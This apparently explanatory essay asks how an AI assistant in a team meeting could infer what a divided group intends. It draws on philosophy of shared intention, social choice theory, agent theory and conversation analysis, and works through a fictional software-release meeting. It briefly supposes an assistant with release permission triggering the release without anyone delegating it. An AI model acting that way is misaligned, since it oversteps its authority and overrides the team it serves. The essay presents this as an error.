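# How an AI assistant could infer what a group intends when its members disagree

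## What does an assistant have to infer, and from what?

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks for people who write or speak to them in ordinary language. Most run on a large language model, a system that learns from a great deal of text how to continue a conversation. They have mostly worked for one person at a time, but companies now also place them in meetings and team channels, where they take notes, track tasks and answer whoever addresses them. Some can also take actions such as scheduling a meeting or changing code.

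An assistant working with a team might not be told explicitly what to do. It then has to work from an inferred intent, which is its own estimate of what the group means to do, based on the members' dialogue or behaviour. Careful listening is mostly enough if everyone wants the same thing, but if the members disagree, it is less clear what the assistant is trying to estimate.

### Four things "what the team wants" can mean

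- What each member prefers. A preference is a ranking of the options in somebody's head. People may keep it to themselves, or say something milder out of tact or fatigue.

- What each member said. A recording captures this directly, provided the software matches the words to the right speaker.

- What the group decided. A decision is an event. It happens at some moment, under some decision rule, meaning the procedure that turns members' views into an outcome: a majority vote, say, or the leader's choice. Plenty of groups never state their rule.

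- What the group is settled on doing. This is the group intention, a state that lasts for a while and that may differ from what each member prefers.

A group's intentions can differ from its decisions and from its members' preferences, even in ordinary situations. A committee can vote for a plan on Monday and quietly drop it by Wednesday, so that it made a decision but no longer intends to carry it out. A team that has released software every second Friday for two years intends to do so next Friday too, even if nobody remembers deciding to. Five tired people may each prefer to go home while the group firmly intends to finish the job.

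Which of the four matters depends on the assistant's task. A note-taking assistant that writes "the team decided X" is claiming that a decision took place. An assistant about to act on the team's behalf needs to infer the group intention, and preferences, statements and decisions are all evidence of it, of varying quality.

The evidence is hardest to interpret when consensus and dominance look alike. In a consensus, members accept an option they may not prefer, or accept that the others heard and answered their objections to it. Dominance occurs when a few members determine the apparent outcome by talking more, by status or by discouraging objections. Either can end with the person in charge giving a confident summary and nobody else commenting further.

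### Why most assistants expect one user

Developers have mostly designed assistants for a single user, whose instructions define the task. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "single-user assumption" for this organisation of information and authority around a primary user. It defines a principal as a person whose goals and instructions an assistant should serve. Under the single-user assumption, there is exactly one principal, and anyone else in the conversation is a source of information.

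*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the assumption to the format of the data. A conversation reaches a model as a series of messages, each with a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for what the human wrote, and "assistant" for the model's replies. When several people talk, the software around the model typically puts all their words under the single "user" role, with each person's name in front as ordinary text. None of the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested offered a separate role for each participant.

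A capable model can use the names in the text to tell who spoke. But the format has no built-in marker that Ana and Chloe are two people whose instructions may conflict and whose authority may differ, so the model has to infer this from the text every time.

Training tends to have the same effect. Developers first teach a model to imitate good replies, then commonly refine it using human judgements about which of its replies are better. Yang and colleagues point out that this second stage typically reduces the judgements to one number per reply. A single number cannot show that a reply served Ben well and Chloe badly.

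They put the contrast in mathematical terms. With one principal, every available action *a* has a utility *u(a)*, a number for how well it serves that person, and the assistant picks the action with the highest number. With several principals the assistant should instead pick the permitted action that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

where Uᵢ(a) stands for how well the action serves member *i*, and wᵢ is the priority that member gets. "Permitted" carries some weight here: an explicit policy can rule out actions altogether, such as showing one member's private information to another. Give one member a weight of one and everybody else zero, and the single-user case returns.

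Yang and colleagues assume that someone outside the model supplies the weights, and their benchmark, Muses-Bench, tests whether models follow priorities and permissions that its designers fixed in advance. But a real team rarely gives its assistant a list of weights. Even with better weights, the formula would rank actions by how well they serve people, with no term for what the group has decided or is settled on doing. A team can be fully committed to a plan that scores badly under the formula. If the assistant correctly calculated the best compromise and carried it out instead, it would be overruling the team.

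Yang and colleagues suggest that single-user training may make a model favour assertive wording, or whichever account dominates on the surface, when two users conflict and it has no rule for choosing between them. If they are right, quiet members would be at a particular disadvantage.

Smaller errors, over who said what, are better documented. Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies, 53 of them from 2025 and 2026, and found assistants that mistook one speaker for another, misjudged whom a remark was addressed to, or merged several participants' beliefs into one. In longer exchanges, some models also drifted from their initial stance. The review is a poor guide to how common these errors are, because the reviewers kept only studies that contained an identifiable risk and excluded 65 papers at the last stage for lacking one. But about four fifths of the risks they catalogued rest on data the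 studies themselves gathered in experiments, benchmarks or interviews, so there is good evidence that the errors occur.

### Assistants already in meetings and channels

Microsoft's Facilitator is the clearest example of software that has to report what a group decided. It is an AI agent for meetings in Teams, the company's workplace chat and video service. According to Microsoft's help page, Facilitator writes notes while people are still talking and "summarizes key decisions and open questions". It also picks out follow-up tasks, which go into Microsoft's task planner once someone accepts them. Any participant can edit the notes during and after the meeting. In its December 2026 round-up of new Teams features, Microsoft (2026) announced that Facilitator now takes notes from a phone and in Teams Rooms, the company's system for physical conference rooms.

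Neither the help page nor Microsoft's FAQ gives a test for what counts as a decision, but the FAQ gives more detail about the input. If people sit together in a conference room and voice recognition is off, Facilitator attributes their words to the room rather than to individual speakers. It does not base its notes on messages in the meeting chat, so the notes may omit typed objections. The finished notes carry a participant's name, not Facilitator's, so readers could mistake a machine's interpretation of the meeting for a colleague's.

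OpenAI tried a different arrangement and gave it up within eight months. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot on 13 November 2025 in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and the company began extending it worldwide a week later. Up to twenty people could use a link to join a conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI recommended the feature for group decisions, such as finding a restaurant to suit everyone's tastes. ChatGPT decided when to speak and when to stay quiet. It did not use its memories of members' private chats, so it could infer their tastes only from what they said or shared in the group.

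ChatGPT's group chats still relied on the single-user assumption. Each reply counted against the usage limit of the person it answered, and that person's subscription determined which models were available. The accounting therefore required every reply to have one addressee, even when the question was where six people should eat.

From 9 July 2026, nobody could start or join a group chat in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says OpenAI closed the feature to simplify the product, and does not suggest that ChatGPT had misread the groups. Members could keep using existing chats until OpenAI made them read-only, at varying times, and they keep access to the history.

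Shared assistants continued after the group chats ended. At the end of September OpenAI launched Space, a workspace where people and AI edit the same documents (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*). It replaced an earlier ChatGPT feature, Library, and went first to Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers. On 20 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its collaborative Space hubs to Plus users* that Plus subscribers were getting it too. At the launch, Holt (2026) noted in *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* that ChatGPT was also coming to Teams and to Slack, another workplace messaging service.

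Agents that belong to a whole team are further along. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that a team builds once and then shares in ChatGPT or Slack, and that "ask for approval when needed". If the team disagrees, someone has to decide whose approval the agent needs. Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered a Claude that everyone in a Slack channel shares, initially as a beta. Microsoft's Channel Agent, which Microsoft lists as a public preview, drafts status reports, schedules meetings and manages a team's tasks in Teams channels.

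### A meeting about Friday

In this fictional meeting, five colleagues on a software team have to choose between shipping a new version on Friday (F), shipping a reduced version (R) and delaying (D). An assistant attending the meeting has a transcript with correct names, knows who is present, and has the technical permission to trigger the release.

Ana, who leads the team, pushes for Friday, and Ben backs her. Ed says he "could live with" the reduced version. Chloe objects to Friday, then says "fine, if that's what everyone wants". Dev does not speak. Ana closes with "so we're agreed", and people leave. Nobody has told the assistant to release anything or said whether the choice was Ana's or the team's.

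| Member | Share of words | What the assistant can observe | True ranking, best first (hidden from the assistant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (lead) | 55% | Presses for F, declares agreement | F, R, D |
| Ben | 20% | Presses for F | F, R, D |
| Ed | 13% | "Could live with" R | R, D, F |
| Chloe | 12% | Objects, then gives way on a condition | D, R, F |
| Dev | 0% | Silence | D, R, F |

The assistant has to infer members' preferences from what they say, because it cannot see their rankings. Three of the five rank Friday last, but 75% of the words came from the only two who favour it. An assistant that measured support by word count would therefore put support for Friday at 75%, when only 40% of the members favour it.

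If the assistant reads the statements closely, what members said is more informative than how much they said. Ed spoke about the reduced version and didn't mention Friday, so he did not endorse Ana's plan. Chloe said "fine" on the condition that everyone wants this. That condition is false, and the assistant can doubt it without seeing the hidden column, because Ed had spoken up only for R and Dev had not spoken at all.

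Much of this depends on attributing remarks to the right people. Suppose Chloe, Dev and Ed had joined from one conference room, with Facilitator taking the notes and voice recognition off. The notes would attribute all their remarks to "the room", which would appear to be a single participant who mentions a reduced version, objects to Friday and then gives way. They would not separate Ed's view from Chloe's or show that Dev said nothing.

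Whether the team decided anything depends on how it makes decisions, which nobody mentioned and the assistant can't tell from the transcript alone. If the lead has the final say, "so we're agreed" may have been a polite way of announcing her choice, and the decision is F whatever Chloe thinks of it. If the team needs everyone's consent, the same words are a doubtful claim that the other four agree.

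The group intention is even harder to infer from the meeting, because much of the evidence for it comes afterwards. Dev may or may not start preparing the release that afternoon. Chloe may raise the same objection again on Thursday, now with Ed's support. If the assistant triggers the release as soon as Ana stops talking, it acts before any of this evidence exists.

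## Can a group intend something its members disagree about?

Whether the Friday team had a group intention when people left the room depends partly on what a group intention is. Philosophers, who usually call it a shared intention, have argued about this for decades. Computer scientists joined the debate around 1990 because they needed a precise definition to build programs that could work in teams. Nearly all the accounts allow members to share an intention while disagreeing about something, but they differ on what members can disagree about and on whether the intention persists when a member privately gives up on it.

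### Personal plans that fit together

One influential account builds a shared intention out of personal ones. Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* starts with how one person plans. Somebody who has decided to visit a sister in Boston next month may not know yet how to get from the airport to her house. The plan is partial, but it already makes buying a ticket the next problem to solve and rules out a trip to Paris on the same dates.

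A shared intention does a similar job among several people. It coordinates what they do and gives them a framework for bargaining over whatever they have left open. Bratman takes two people who mean to travel to Boston together and lists five conditions that would be enough:

1. Each intends that they travel to Boston together.
2. Each intends that this happen partly by way of the other's intention. Throwing the other person into the trunk of the car would not count.
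3. Each intends that it happen through subplans that fit together, with each person responding to what the other does.
4. Each will keep the intention if the other does, and only then, other things being equal.
5. All of this is largely out in the open, so that each can know it about the other. Philosophers often call this common knowledge.

The conditions don't mention reasons, so one traveller may be going for a conference and the other for the museums. Bratman explicitly allows people with very different reasons to share an intention. The trip needn't be anybody's first choice either. Chloe could rank a delay first and still intend that the team ships on Friday. But if she has only stopped arguing, and plans to do nothing about Friday, she doesn't intend it and the first condition fails.

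Bratman claims only that the conditions are sufficient, so an assistant could use them to establish that a group intention exists but not to rule one out. He also sets aside the complications of larger groups, and those complications matter in a group of five. For example, the fourth condition doesn't settle whether Ana should give up on Friday if only Dev drops out.

The best evidence for this kind of intention in a transcript would be people planning around each other. If Dev says he'll finish packaging the release by Thursday noon so that Ben has time to check it, he is treating Friday as fixed and fitting his part to Ben's. A bare "yes" is weaker evidence. Bratman also allows that much of what people intend may be tacit, and may show only in a reaction like "oh darn it!" when they let the others down, so some of the evidence won't exist until something goes wrong.

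### A commitment nobody can cancel alone

Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, argues that a shared intention doesn't need matching personal intentions. In her example, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. Early on, Ned realises that the climb will be too much for him and decides to go only halfway, but he puts off telling Olive. They meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go, and Olive says to the top. Gilbert thinks this answer is true, and that it would be true even if Olive had secretly given up as well. The pair would then intend something that neither of them personally intends.

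In another of Gilbert's stories, Queenie and Rom are walking to town to shop when Queenie stops and says she isn't going any further. Rom is likely to think that she can't just decide that. Gilbert draws two requirements from his reaction. The first is that, without some special understanding between the members, nobody can change a shared intention, cancel it or drop out unless the others concur. The second is that each member owes it to the others to do their part, so the others have the standing to demand it. Anyone can cancel a personal intention by changing their mind, so Gilbert doubts that any structure of personal intentions could be enough for a shared one.

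She replaces them with a joint commitment. People share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body", which means acting, as far as they can, as a single agent with that intention would. They create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness to enter it together. Each must really be ready, and all must know that the others have expressed their readiness.

Bratman denies that shared intentions always bring obligations. He imagines a string quartet of Ayn Rand readers who all insist that they owe each other nothing but still play well together. In an earlier example, he described two duet singers who each publicly reserve the right to stop. Gilbert replied that the singers have a side agreement to proceed as if they had no obligations. That reply makes her requirement that shared intentions bring obligations hard to test, because she could say that the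 people in almost any counterexample have a side agreement.

The two philosophers are closer on coercion, which matters more for a divided team. Suppose I threaten to blow up your house unless you agree to play tennis with me tomorrow, and you sincerely say okay. Both accept that we could now share an intention to play. Gilbert adds that you owe me the game, although you may be justified in not turning up. So an assistant that correctly identified a group intention would not have shown that the members reached a consensus, because dominance can also produce a group intention. The difference between consensus and dominance still matters for other purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* notes that laws people establish together have a different status from laws that one person imposes on them.

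Gilbert's argument relies on what people would naturally say in short stories, and Olive's answer can be read another way. She may be reporting an agreement that still binds her and Ned, rather than an intention that either of them still has. An assistant that booked them lunch at the summit would then be following their agreement but wasting their money.

In a transcript, the evidence for a joint commitment is a proposal that everyone openly accepts. Later evidence includes rebukes, apologies and requests for permission to drop out, since these make sense only if people think they owe each other something. A joint commitment can also form without an explicit agreement. In one of Gilbert's examples, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances, which a text transcript would not show, and start working out the details.

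Members can also commit themselves in advance to a way of deciding. Gilbert's *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* describes people who openly express readiness to be bound, within limits, by one member's decisions. If Ana's team had done this with her as the decider, her choice alone could create a joint commitment to Friday.

### Groups that decide by a procedure

A group that relies on a procedure has to choose one that gives sensible results, which is harder than it looks. Suppose Ben, Chloe and Ed had to decide whether to approve an earlier release, and the rule was to ship if and only if the tests had passed and customers were ready.

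| Member | Did the tests pass? | Are customers ready? | Ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chloe | Yes | No | No |
| Ed | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of them reasons correctly, but a majority thinks the tests passed, a majority thinks customers are ready, and a majority rejects shipping. The three will therefore hold the release back if they vote on it directly, but ship it if they vote on the two premises and apply their own rule.

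*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on related questions can produce inconsistent answers. Legal scholars had already found it in courts with several judges. A majority can agree that a contract was valid, and a majority that the defendant's conduct would breach it, while only a minority finds the defendant liable. In another example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two of the three think the danger is serious, two think the device would work and two think the loss is bearable, but each employee rejects one of these premises. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, although majority votes on the premises would commit the group to it.

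List and Pettit prove that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They consider any procedure that turns members' yes-or-no judgments into group judgments, and ask it to meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** it works for every possible combination of individually rational views.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which view.
- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and the same pattern of support produces the same verdict on every claim.

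They also want the group's judgments to be rational. The group should accept each claim or its negation (completeness) but never both (consistency), and it should accept whatever follows from the claims it accepts (deductive closure). They prove that no procedure can satisfy all these conditions for any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims and the combination of the two.

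Most of the proof is in the table, where three claims have exactly two supporters each: "the tests passed", "customers are ready" and "it is false that both hold". Anonymity and systematicity together require the same verdict on claims with equally many supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that both hold, so it must also accept that the tests passed, which it has rejected. The same argument works for larger groups with an odd number of members, because adding one person who accepts both premises and one who rejects both keeps the three counts equal. For even numbers, List and Pettit construct a tie between "both hold" and its negation, and the procedure must again treat the two alike.

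A group can avoid contradictions by giving up one of the conditions. It can drop anonymity and let the lead's judgments count as the group's. It can drop systematicity by voting only on the premises, although members may disagree about which claims are the premises. It can drop completeness by requiring unanimity, which would leave many questions undecided. A large enough supermajority also prevents contradictions. For the three questions in the table, it would have to exceed two thirds, which means at least four members in a team of five. But a supermajority rule can leave a question open, or accept two premises without their conclusion.

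Majority voting gives consistent results if the group has an odd number of members and they can be lined up so that, for each claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents are on the other. The group's judgments are then those of the person in the middle.

The dilemma can also build up over several meetings. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can decide without contradicting itself. An assistant that recorded each majority view accurately could end up with a list of decisions that no team could carry out in full.

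In a later book, *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it is organised to keep its judgments and aims coherent. Such a group can intend something its members disagree about, because its decision procedure may adopt a plan that many of them opposed. An assistant reading a transcript would look for evidence of that procedure, such as a vote, a ruling by someone with authority or an explicit appeal to a standing rule, and would give little weight to enthusiasm.

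### Definitions for artificial agents

In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) wanted a definition that would predict when members of a team need to communicate. They imagine two drivers, A and B. A leads the way until B knows the route home, and each intends to do his part as long as the other does. This arrangement is fragile because nothing stops A from speeding away if he realises that he doesn't know where B lives. Even without such a discovery, B may see A take an unexpected turn, conclude that A has given up and make other plans.

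Their remedy is the joint persistent goal. For two agents *x* and *y*, a goal *p* and a reason *q* for pursuing it, the definition is roughly

JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ [WMG(p) until MB(p) or MB(never p) or MB(¬q)]

MB stands for mutual belief, which means that both agents believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on. They must mutually believe that *p* isn't true yet. MG(p) means they mutually believe that both want *p* to become true. The last part sets how long the commitment lasts. WMG(p) means they mutually believe that each has *p* as a "weak goal", and this must hold until they mutually believe that *p* has become true, that it never will, or that the reason for it has gone.

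An agent has a weak goal *p* if it is pursuing *p*, or if it has privately discovered that *p* has already happened or is impossible and wants both agents to know this. A driver who finds out that he can't lead the way may therefore stop trying, but he has to tell the other driver. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, say this lets agents share the load despite certain failures and misunderstandings, but adds some overhead.

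Levesque and colleagues prove that a joint persistent goal implies a personal commitment from each member, so they would disagree with Gilbert about Ned and Olive. Once Ned believes that they can't both reach the top, the joint goal no longer exists, and Olive gives Pam a false answer in good faith. The definition still requires Ned to tell Olive, and his plan to bring it up halfway fits that requirement fairly well.

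In *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language speech-acts*, Smith and Cohen turn the definition into something close to a test that an assistant could apply to a transcript. If one agent asks another to do something and the other confirms, the two normally acquire a joint persistent goal. The request alone isn't enough, because it commits only the person who made it, and a refusal releases that person from the team obligations. The proof assumes that speakers are sincere, which can easily be untrue in a meeting. Both definitions also cover only pairs of agents, so applying them to five people would require a confirmation from each person who takes part.

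Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, focus more on how people can start before they have worked everything out than on how a commitment holds together. In their example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes the lasagna, and they make dessert together. Neither needs to know every detail of the other's cooking, but they mustn't both plan to use the same pan at the same time. Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs without having chosen a recipe.

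They call such a structure a SharedPlan. It requires:

- mutual belief in a way of doing the task, called a recipe, which may be incomplete
- an intention in each member that the group does the task
- an intention in each member that the others succeed at their parts
- individual or joint plans for those parts

A SharedPlan is full when the members have completely worked out how to do the task, and partial when some of this is still undecided. Members with a partial SharedPlan can therefore disagree about the undecided parts. In a transcript, this would look like agreement on the task but open questions about dates, methods or who does what.

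A team needs some way of deciding how to fill the gaps. Hunsberger and Zancanaro (2000), in *A Mechanism for Group Decision Making in Collaborative Activity*, point out that the SharedPlans theory commits agents to decision-making processes without specifying them. They propose a mechanism that covers the initial commitment, the choice of recipe, the assignment of tasks and the details of the actions. Software designers can give artificial agents such a mechanism in advance, but Ana's colleagues may never have discussed how they make decisions.

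### The sceptical argument from law

Judges who face an unclear statute sometimes ask what the legislature intended. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that there is no single intent to find, because Congress is a "they", not an "it". Members can vote for the same bill for different reasons. Majority voting can also fail to produce a stable winner, a problem related to Arrow's theorem, and the order of the votes may then determine which bill passes.

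In *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), the legal scholar Richard Ekins argued that a legislature intends what it adopts through its procedure. Its members, including those who vote against a bill, share a standing intention to make law through that procedure. When the bill passes, its proposal for changing the law becomes what the legislature as a whole intends.

*Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* also rejects what it calls "cheap intent skepticism". Groups like Congress act and make decisions, and on this view, looking for their intent means looking for what those decisions mean. The search uses the legislative context as evidence and doesn't require imagining a collective mind.

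Shepsle's argument works well against the idea that a legislature's intent is the sum of its members' motives. It works less well against Ekins, whose account doesn't require members to share motives. But Ekins's account depends on a known procedure, a fixed text and a recorded vote, which legislatures have and many meetings lack. In an informal meeting where nobody has stated a decision rule, it may be more accurate to call the group "they" than to attribute a single intention to it.

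### Does the team intend to ship on Friday?

The accounts give different verdicts on the meeting at the moment when people leave.

| Account | Does the team intend to ship on Friday? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bratman | The conditions don't hold for all five | Chloe, Dev and Ed start planning their work around Friday |
| Gilbert, joint commitment | Doubtful, since only Ana and Ben clearly expressed readiness | In this team, everyone treats silence after a summary as a yes |
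| Gilbert, advance agreement | Yes, if the team had agreed to be bound by Ana's choice | Evidence of such an agreement, or of limits on it |
| List and Pettit | Unknown, because the procedure is unknown | Someone states the decision rule |
| Levesque and colleagues | No, since the five don't mutually believe that all want it | Each person confirms |
| Grosz and Kraus | No, but they may have a partial plan to release | The team settles the date and the contents |
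| Shepsle | No, the team is five people with different aims | Nothing that leaves the aims different |
| Ekins | Unknown, for want of a procedure | Someone states the rule and what it adopted |

The team may not yet intend any one of the three options, but the five may well share an intention to release a new version at some point, since the delay would only postpone it. On that reading, Friday, the reduced version and the later date are competing ways to complete a partial plan. An assistant that could report only "decided" or "not decided" couldn't describe this well. It would be more accurate to write that the team intends to release the software but hasn't settled when, or how much of it.

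Chloe's conditional "fine" is a good test of the accounts. Gilbert requires readiness to be committed together with the others, and Chloe offered hers only on the assumption that everyone wanted Friday. In a joint persistent goal, this assumption can serve as the reason *q*. If all five had committed themselves to Friday for that reason, and Chloe then learned that Ed preferred the reduced version, Smith and Cohen's formulation would require her to make sure everyone knew the reason no longer held. A message from her on Thursday would show that she took the commitment seriously, although Ana might see it as reopening a closed question.

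Suppose instead that all five had clearly and sincerely said yes, but by evening three of them had privately decided to stall. According to Gilbert, the team would still intend to ship, because nobody had released the three from the commitment. Bratman's conditions would no longer hold. Under the definition from Levesque and colleagues, the team would never have had a joint persistent goal, because the commitment had to last until everyone knew that the team had shipped, could no longer ship or no longer had a reason to. A transcript of the meeting could not prove that such a goal existed, because the definition depends partly on what people do afterwards.

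A team can also form an intention without deciding on it at any one moment. This may have happened if Dev packages the release on Wednesday, Ed writes the notes for customers and Chloe moves her own work to make room.

The accounts may answer different questions. Butterfill (2025) argues that explaining different things requires different theories of shared intention, and an assistant likewise needs different information for different tasks. To predict whether the software will be released on Friday, it should look for personal intentions and plans that fit together. To judge whether Ben could fairly complain if Dev did nothing, it needs to know whether the two made a commitment to each other. It should trigger the release itself only if someone with the authority to delegate that step has done so. On Grosz and Kraus's account, groups can contract out parts of a plan, but nobody at the meeting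 gave the release to the assistant.

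## How do teams form a shared intention in talk, and what do they leave unsaid?

Most shared intentions begin when somebody proposes something. In an example from *Social Actions, Social Commitments*, Ann and Burton are assembling a TV stand. Ann asks whether they should put in a crosspiece, Burton says "Yeah", and they continue like this, piece by piece. An assistant could find their shared intentions by matching each proposal with its answer. This method would work less well in meetings, where people often make proposals indirectly and many proposals never get a clear answer.

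### Understanding a proposal

People can't sensibly accept a proposal until they understand it, and the speaker needs some sign that they do. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe a process they call grounding, in which one person says something and the other gives evidence of having understood it. This builds common ground, which is what the participants take to be mutually known and accepted at a given point in the conversation.

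In one of their examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan hasn't really asked his question until Barbara has understood it, which takes two more turns. They describe three common kinds of evidence that a listener has understood:

- an acknowledgement, such as "uh huh" or a nod
- a relevant next turn, such as an answer to a question
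- continued attention, which people often show by where they look

People stop grounding, or checking that they understand each other, when they mutually believe that they have understood well enough "for current purposes". They also try to keep their combined effort low. So five people who want to end a meeting may agree to release the software on "Friday" with a vaguer idea of what that means than they will need when somebody has to release it.

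Confusingly, Clark and Brennan call the listener's part the "acceptance phase". They mean that the listener accepts the utterance as understood, though the listener may still think it's a terrible idea. If Dev had said "mm-hm" while Ana was talking, he would have shown that he was following her, but perhaps not that he agreed.

### From a suggestion to a commitment

In *The agreement process*, Di Eugenio, Jordan and colleagues (2000) studied how pairs of students reached agreement while furnishing two rooms. The students sat apart and typed messages to each other. Each had a private budget and list of furniture, but they had to pool their money and agree on every purchase.

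In one conversation, a student says her cheapest sofa is a blue one for $300. Her partner replies that his cheapest is a yellow one for $350, and adds "yours sounds good". Her message wasn't a full proposal when she sent it, because neither yet knew what the other had. If he had described his sofa first, the same message would have counted as a proposal. An assistant therefore can't identify proposals from their wording alone.

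Di Eugenio and colleagues divide the process into three steps. The partners balance their information, one of them proposes something, and the other disposes of the proposal by committing to it, rejecting it or suggesting an alternative. In the most explicit version, the proposer makes an offer that depends on the partner's agreement, the partner commits, and the proposer confirms. People often skip the confirmation because the partner can infer it.

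Teams can also reopen a settled question. One pair had already chosen their dining room furniture when one of them wrote "I think we should change our ugly red dining room around". They ended up changing the sofa as well.

Even trained readers had trouble recognising acceptance. In *An Empirical Investigation of Proposals in Collaborative Dialogues*, the same researchers had two people label 482 utterances from the furniture conversations. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.72 for whether an utterance committed the speaker to something, but only 0.54 for whether it accepted, rejected or put off an earlier one. The second figure is below the 0.67 cutoff on the scale they used. This may be partly because these responses were rare and the researchers had done little to refine the instructions for labelling them. Still,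 these were typed conversations between two people who couldn't interrupt each other, so acceptance should be harder to recognise in a meeting of five.

Stevanovic (2012), in *Establishing joint decisions in a dyad*, looked at spoken conversations at work. She analysed 297 proposals from 15 planning meetings in which Finnish pastors and cantors, who are church musicians, mostly met in pairs. She found that a proposal becomes a joint decision when the person receiving it does three things:

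1. **Access:** they show that they know what the proposal is about.
2. **Agreement:** they say or imply that it is a good idea.
3. **Commitment:** they show that they are ready to act on it.

A proposal can fail at any of these points without anyone saying no. In one meeting, a cantor suggests a hymn by praising it. The pastor asks how it goes, recognises the tune, and remarks that people know it well and haven't sung it too often. They talk about the hymn's origins and then move on without choosing it, even though the pastor has said only good things about it.

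In a contrasting case, another cantor suggests dropping the closing hymn to save time. The pastor says "let's leave the closing hymn out" and deletes it from the list, without saying whether this is a good idea. The cantor keeps giving reasons for the change even after the pastor has made it. Stevanovic classes this as a unilateral decision, because the pastor only went along with it. She closely read individual exchanges, so her study doesn't show how common such decisions are.

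The Friday meeting has examples of both. Nobody rejected or took up the reduced version that Ed "could live with". When Chloe said "fine", she conditionally committed to Friday but gave no sign that she thought it was a good idea.

### Acceptance without a yes

Most of the examples in Walker (1996), *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, come from a radio phone-in about personal finance. Callers often accepted advice without saying they agreed. They said "okay", repeated part of the advice, or stated something that followed from it. When an adviser suggested a two-and-a-half-year savings certificate, for instance, the caller replied "Put that in a 2 and a half year".

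Walker argues that a caller who replies this way says only that they have understood. The adviser infers acceptance by default, because people who are cooperating should point out a disagreement as soon as they notice it. The same reasoning applies when somebody moves on to a new topic. But the inference holds only if people can be expected to speak up when they disagree. If Dev is too tired to argue, or plans to talk to Ana alone later, his silence is not evidence that he accepts her plan.

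A reply can be consistent with a proposal and still express doubt about it. In one of Walker's examples, A says "There's a man in the garage" and B says "There's something in the garage". B's reply follows logically from A's, but it suggests that B doubts it is a man. If Ana had said "we're shipping the new version" and Ed had answered "we're shipping something", an assistant looking only for contradictions would have missed his objection.

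Tone of voice can help show whether a reply accepts or questions what was just said. Walker examined replies that repeated, paraphrased or drew an inference from the other person's last remark. Of the 67 whose final tone she reports, 24 ended high, which marked them as queries, and the other 43 indicated acceptance. In a written transcript, the words may be the same in both cases.

Questions about details are similarly ambiguous. If Ed asks who will write the customer notes for Friday, he may be taking Friday as settled. But Stevanovic found that questions also gave people a polite way to avoid answering a proposal, since the conversation could move away from the proposal once the question was answered.

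None of this research gives a general rate of implicit acceptance. In the nine furniture conversations that Di Eugenio and colleagues analysed closely, five proposals entered the final plan without anyone explicitly committing to them. Kim and Rudin (2013), in *Learning About Meetings*, studied 95 meetings in which groups of four designed a remote control. While making key decisions, the groups exchanged a lot of information but gave few explicit acceptances, so software that looks for a "yes" may miss those decisions.

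### Why acceptance is weaker than shared belief

Even when everyone accepts a proposal, they may not believe the same things about it. Saget and Guyomard (2008), in *Goal-oriented Dialog as a Collaborative Subordinated Activity involving Collective Acceptance*, imagine two friends, Tom and Laura, who once had lunch at a restaurant called Chez Dominique. The restaurant changes its name while Laura is away. When she comes back and suggests lunch at "Chez Dominique", Tom knows the name is out of date but says "Ok" because they both know which place she means.

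Tom and Laura have collectively accepted the old name without sharing a belief that it's correct. The difference is clear in the definitions. Roughly, for two people *i* and *j* and a claim *p*:

Mutual belief: MB(i, j, p) = B(i, p ∧ MB(j, i, p))

Collective acceptance: Proposed(i, j, p) ∧ Accepted(j, i, p) ⇒ CollAcc(i, j, p)

B(i, …) means that *i* believes what follows, so mutual belief requires *i* to believe *p*. Collective acceptance requires only that one person proposes treating *p* as given and the other accepts. It is voluntary, and people can accept *p* because it is useful, even if they all believe it is false.

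How safe this is depends on what they want to do. The old name is good enough for meeting at the restaurant, but in another of Saget and Guyomard's examples, Tom has to post a letter to Laura, so the address must be right. Their theory is mainly about how people refer to things, but plans seem to work similarly. A team could accept "the tests will be finished by Friday" to get through a planning meeting, although nobody believes it. This becomes a problem if an assistant then treats the claim as true and releases the software.

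A transcript is better evidence of collective acceptance than of the mutual belief that Levesque and colleagues require for a joint persistent goal, because people propose and accept things in conversation but may never state their beliefs. Kahai and Cooper (1999), in *The Effect of Computer-Mediated Communication on Agreement and Acceptance*, draw a related distinction for problem-solving groups. Members agree to the extent that they hold similar views at the end, and accept to the extent that they go along with others' views despite having reservations.

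### Facts that nobody mentions

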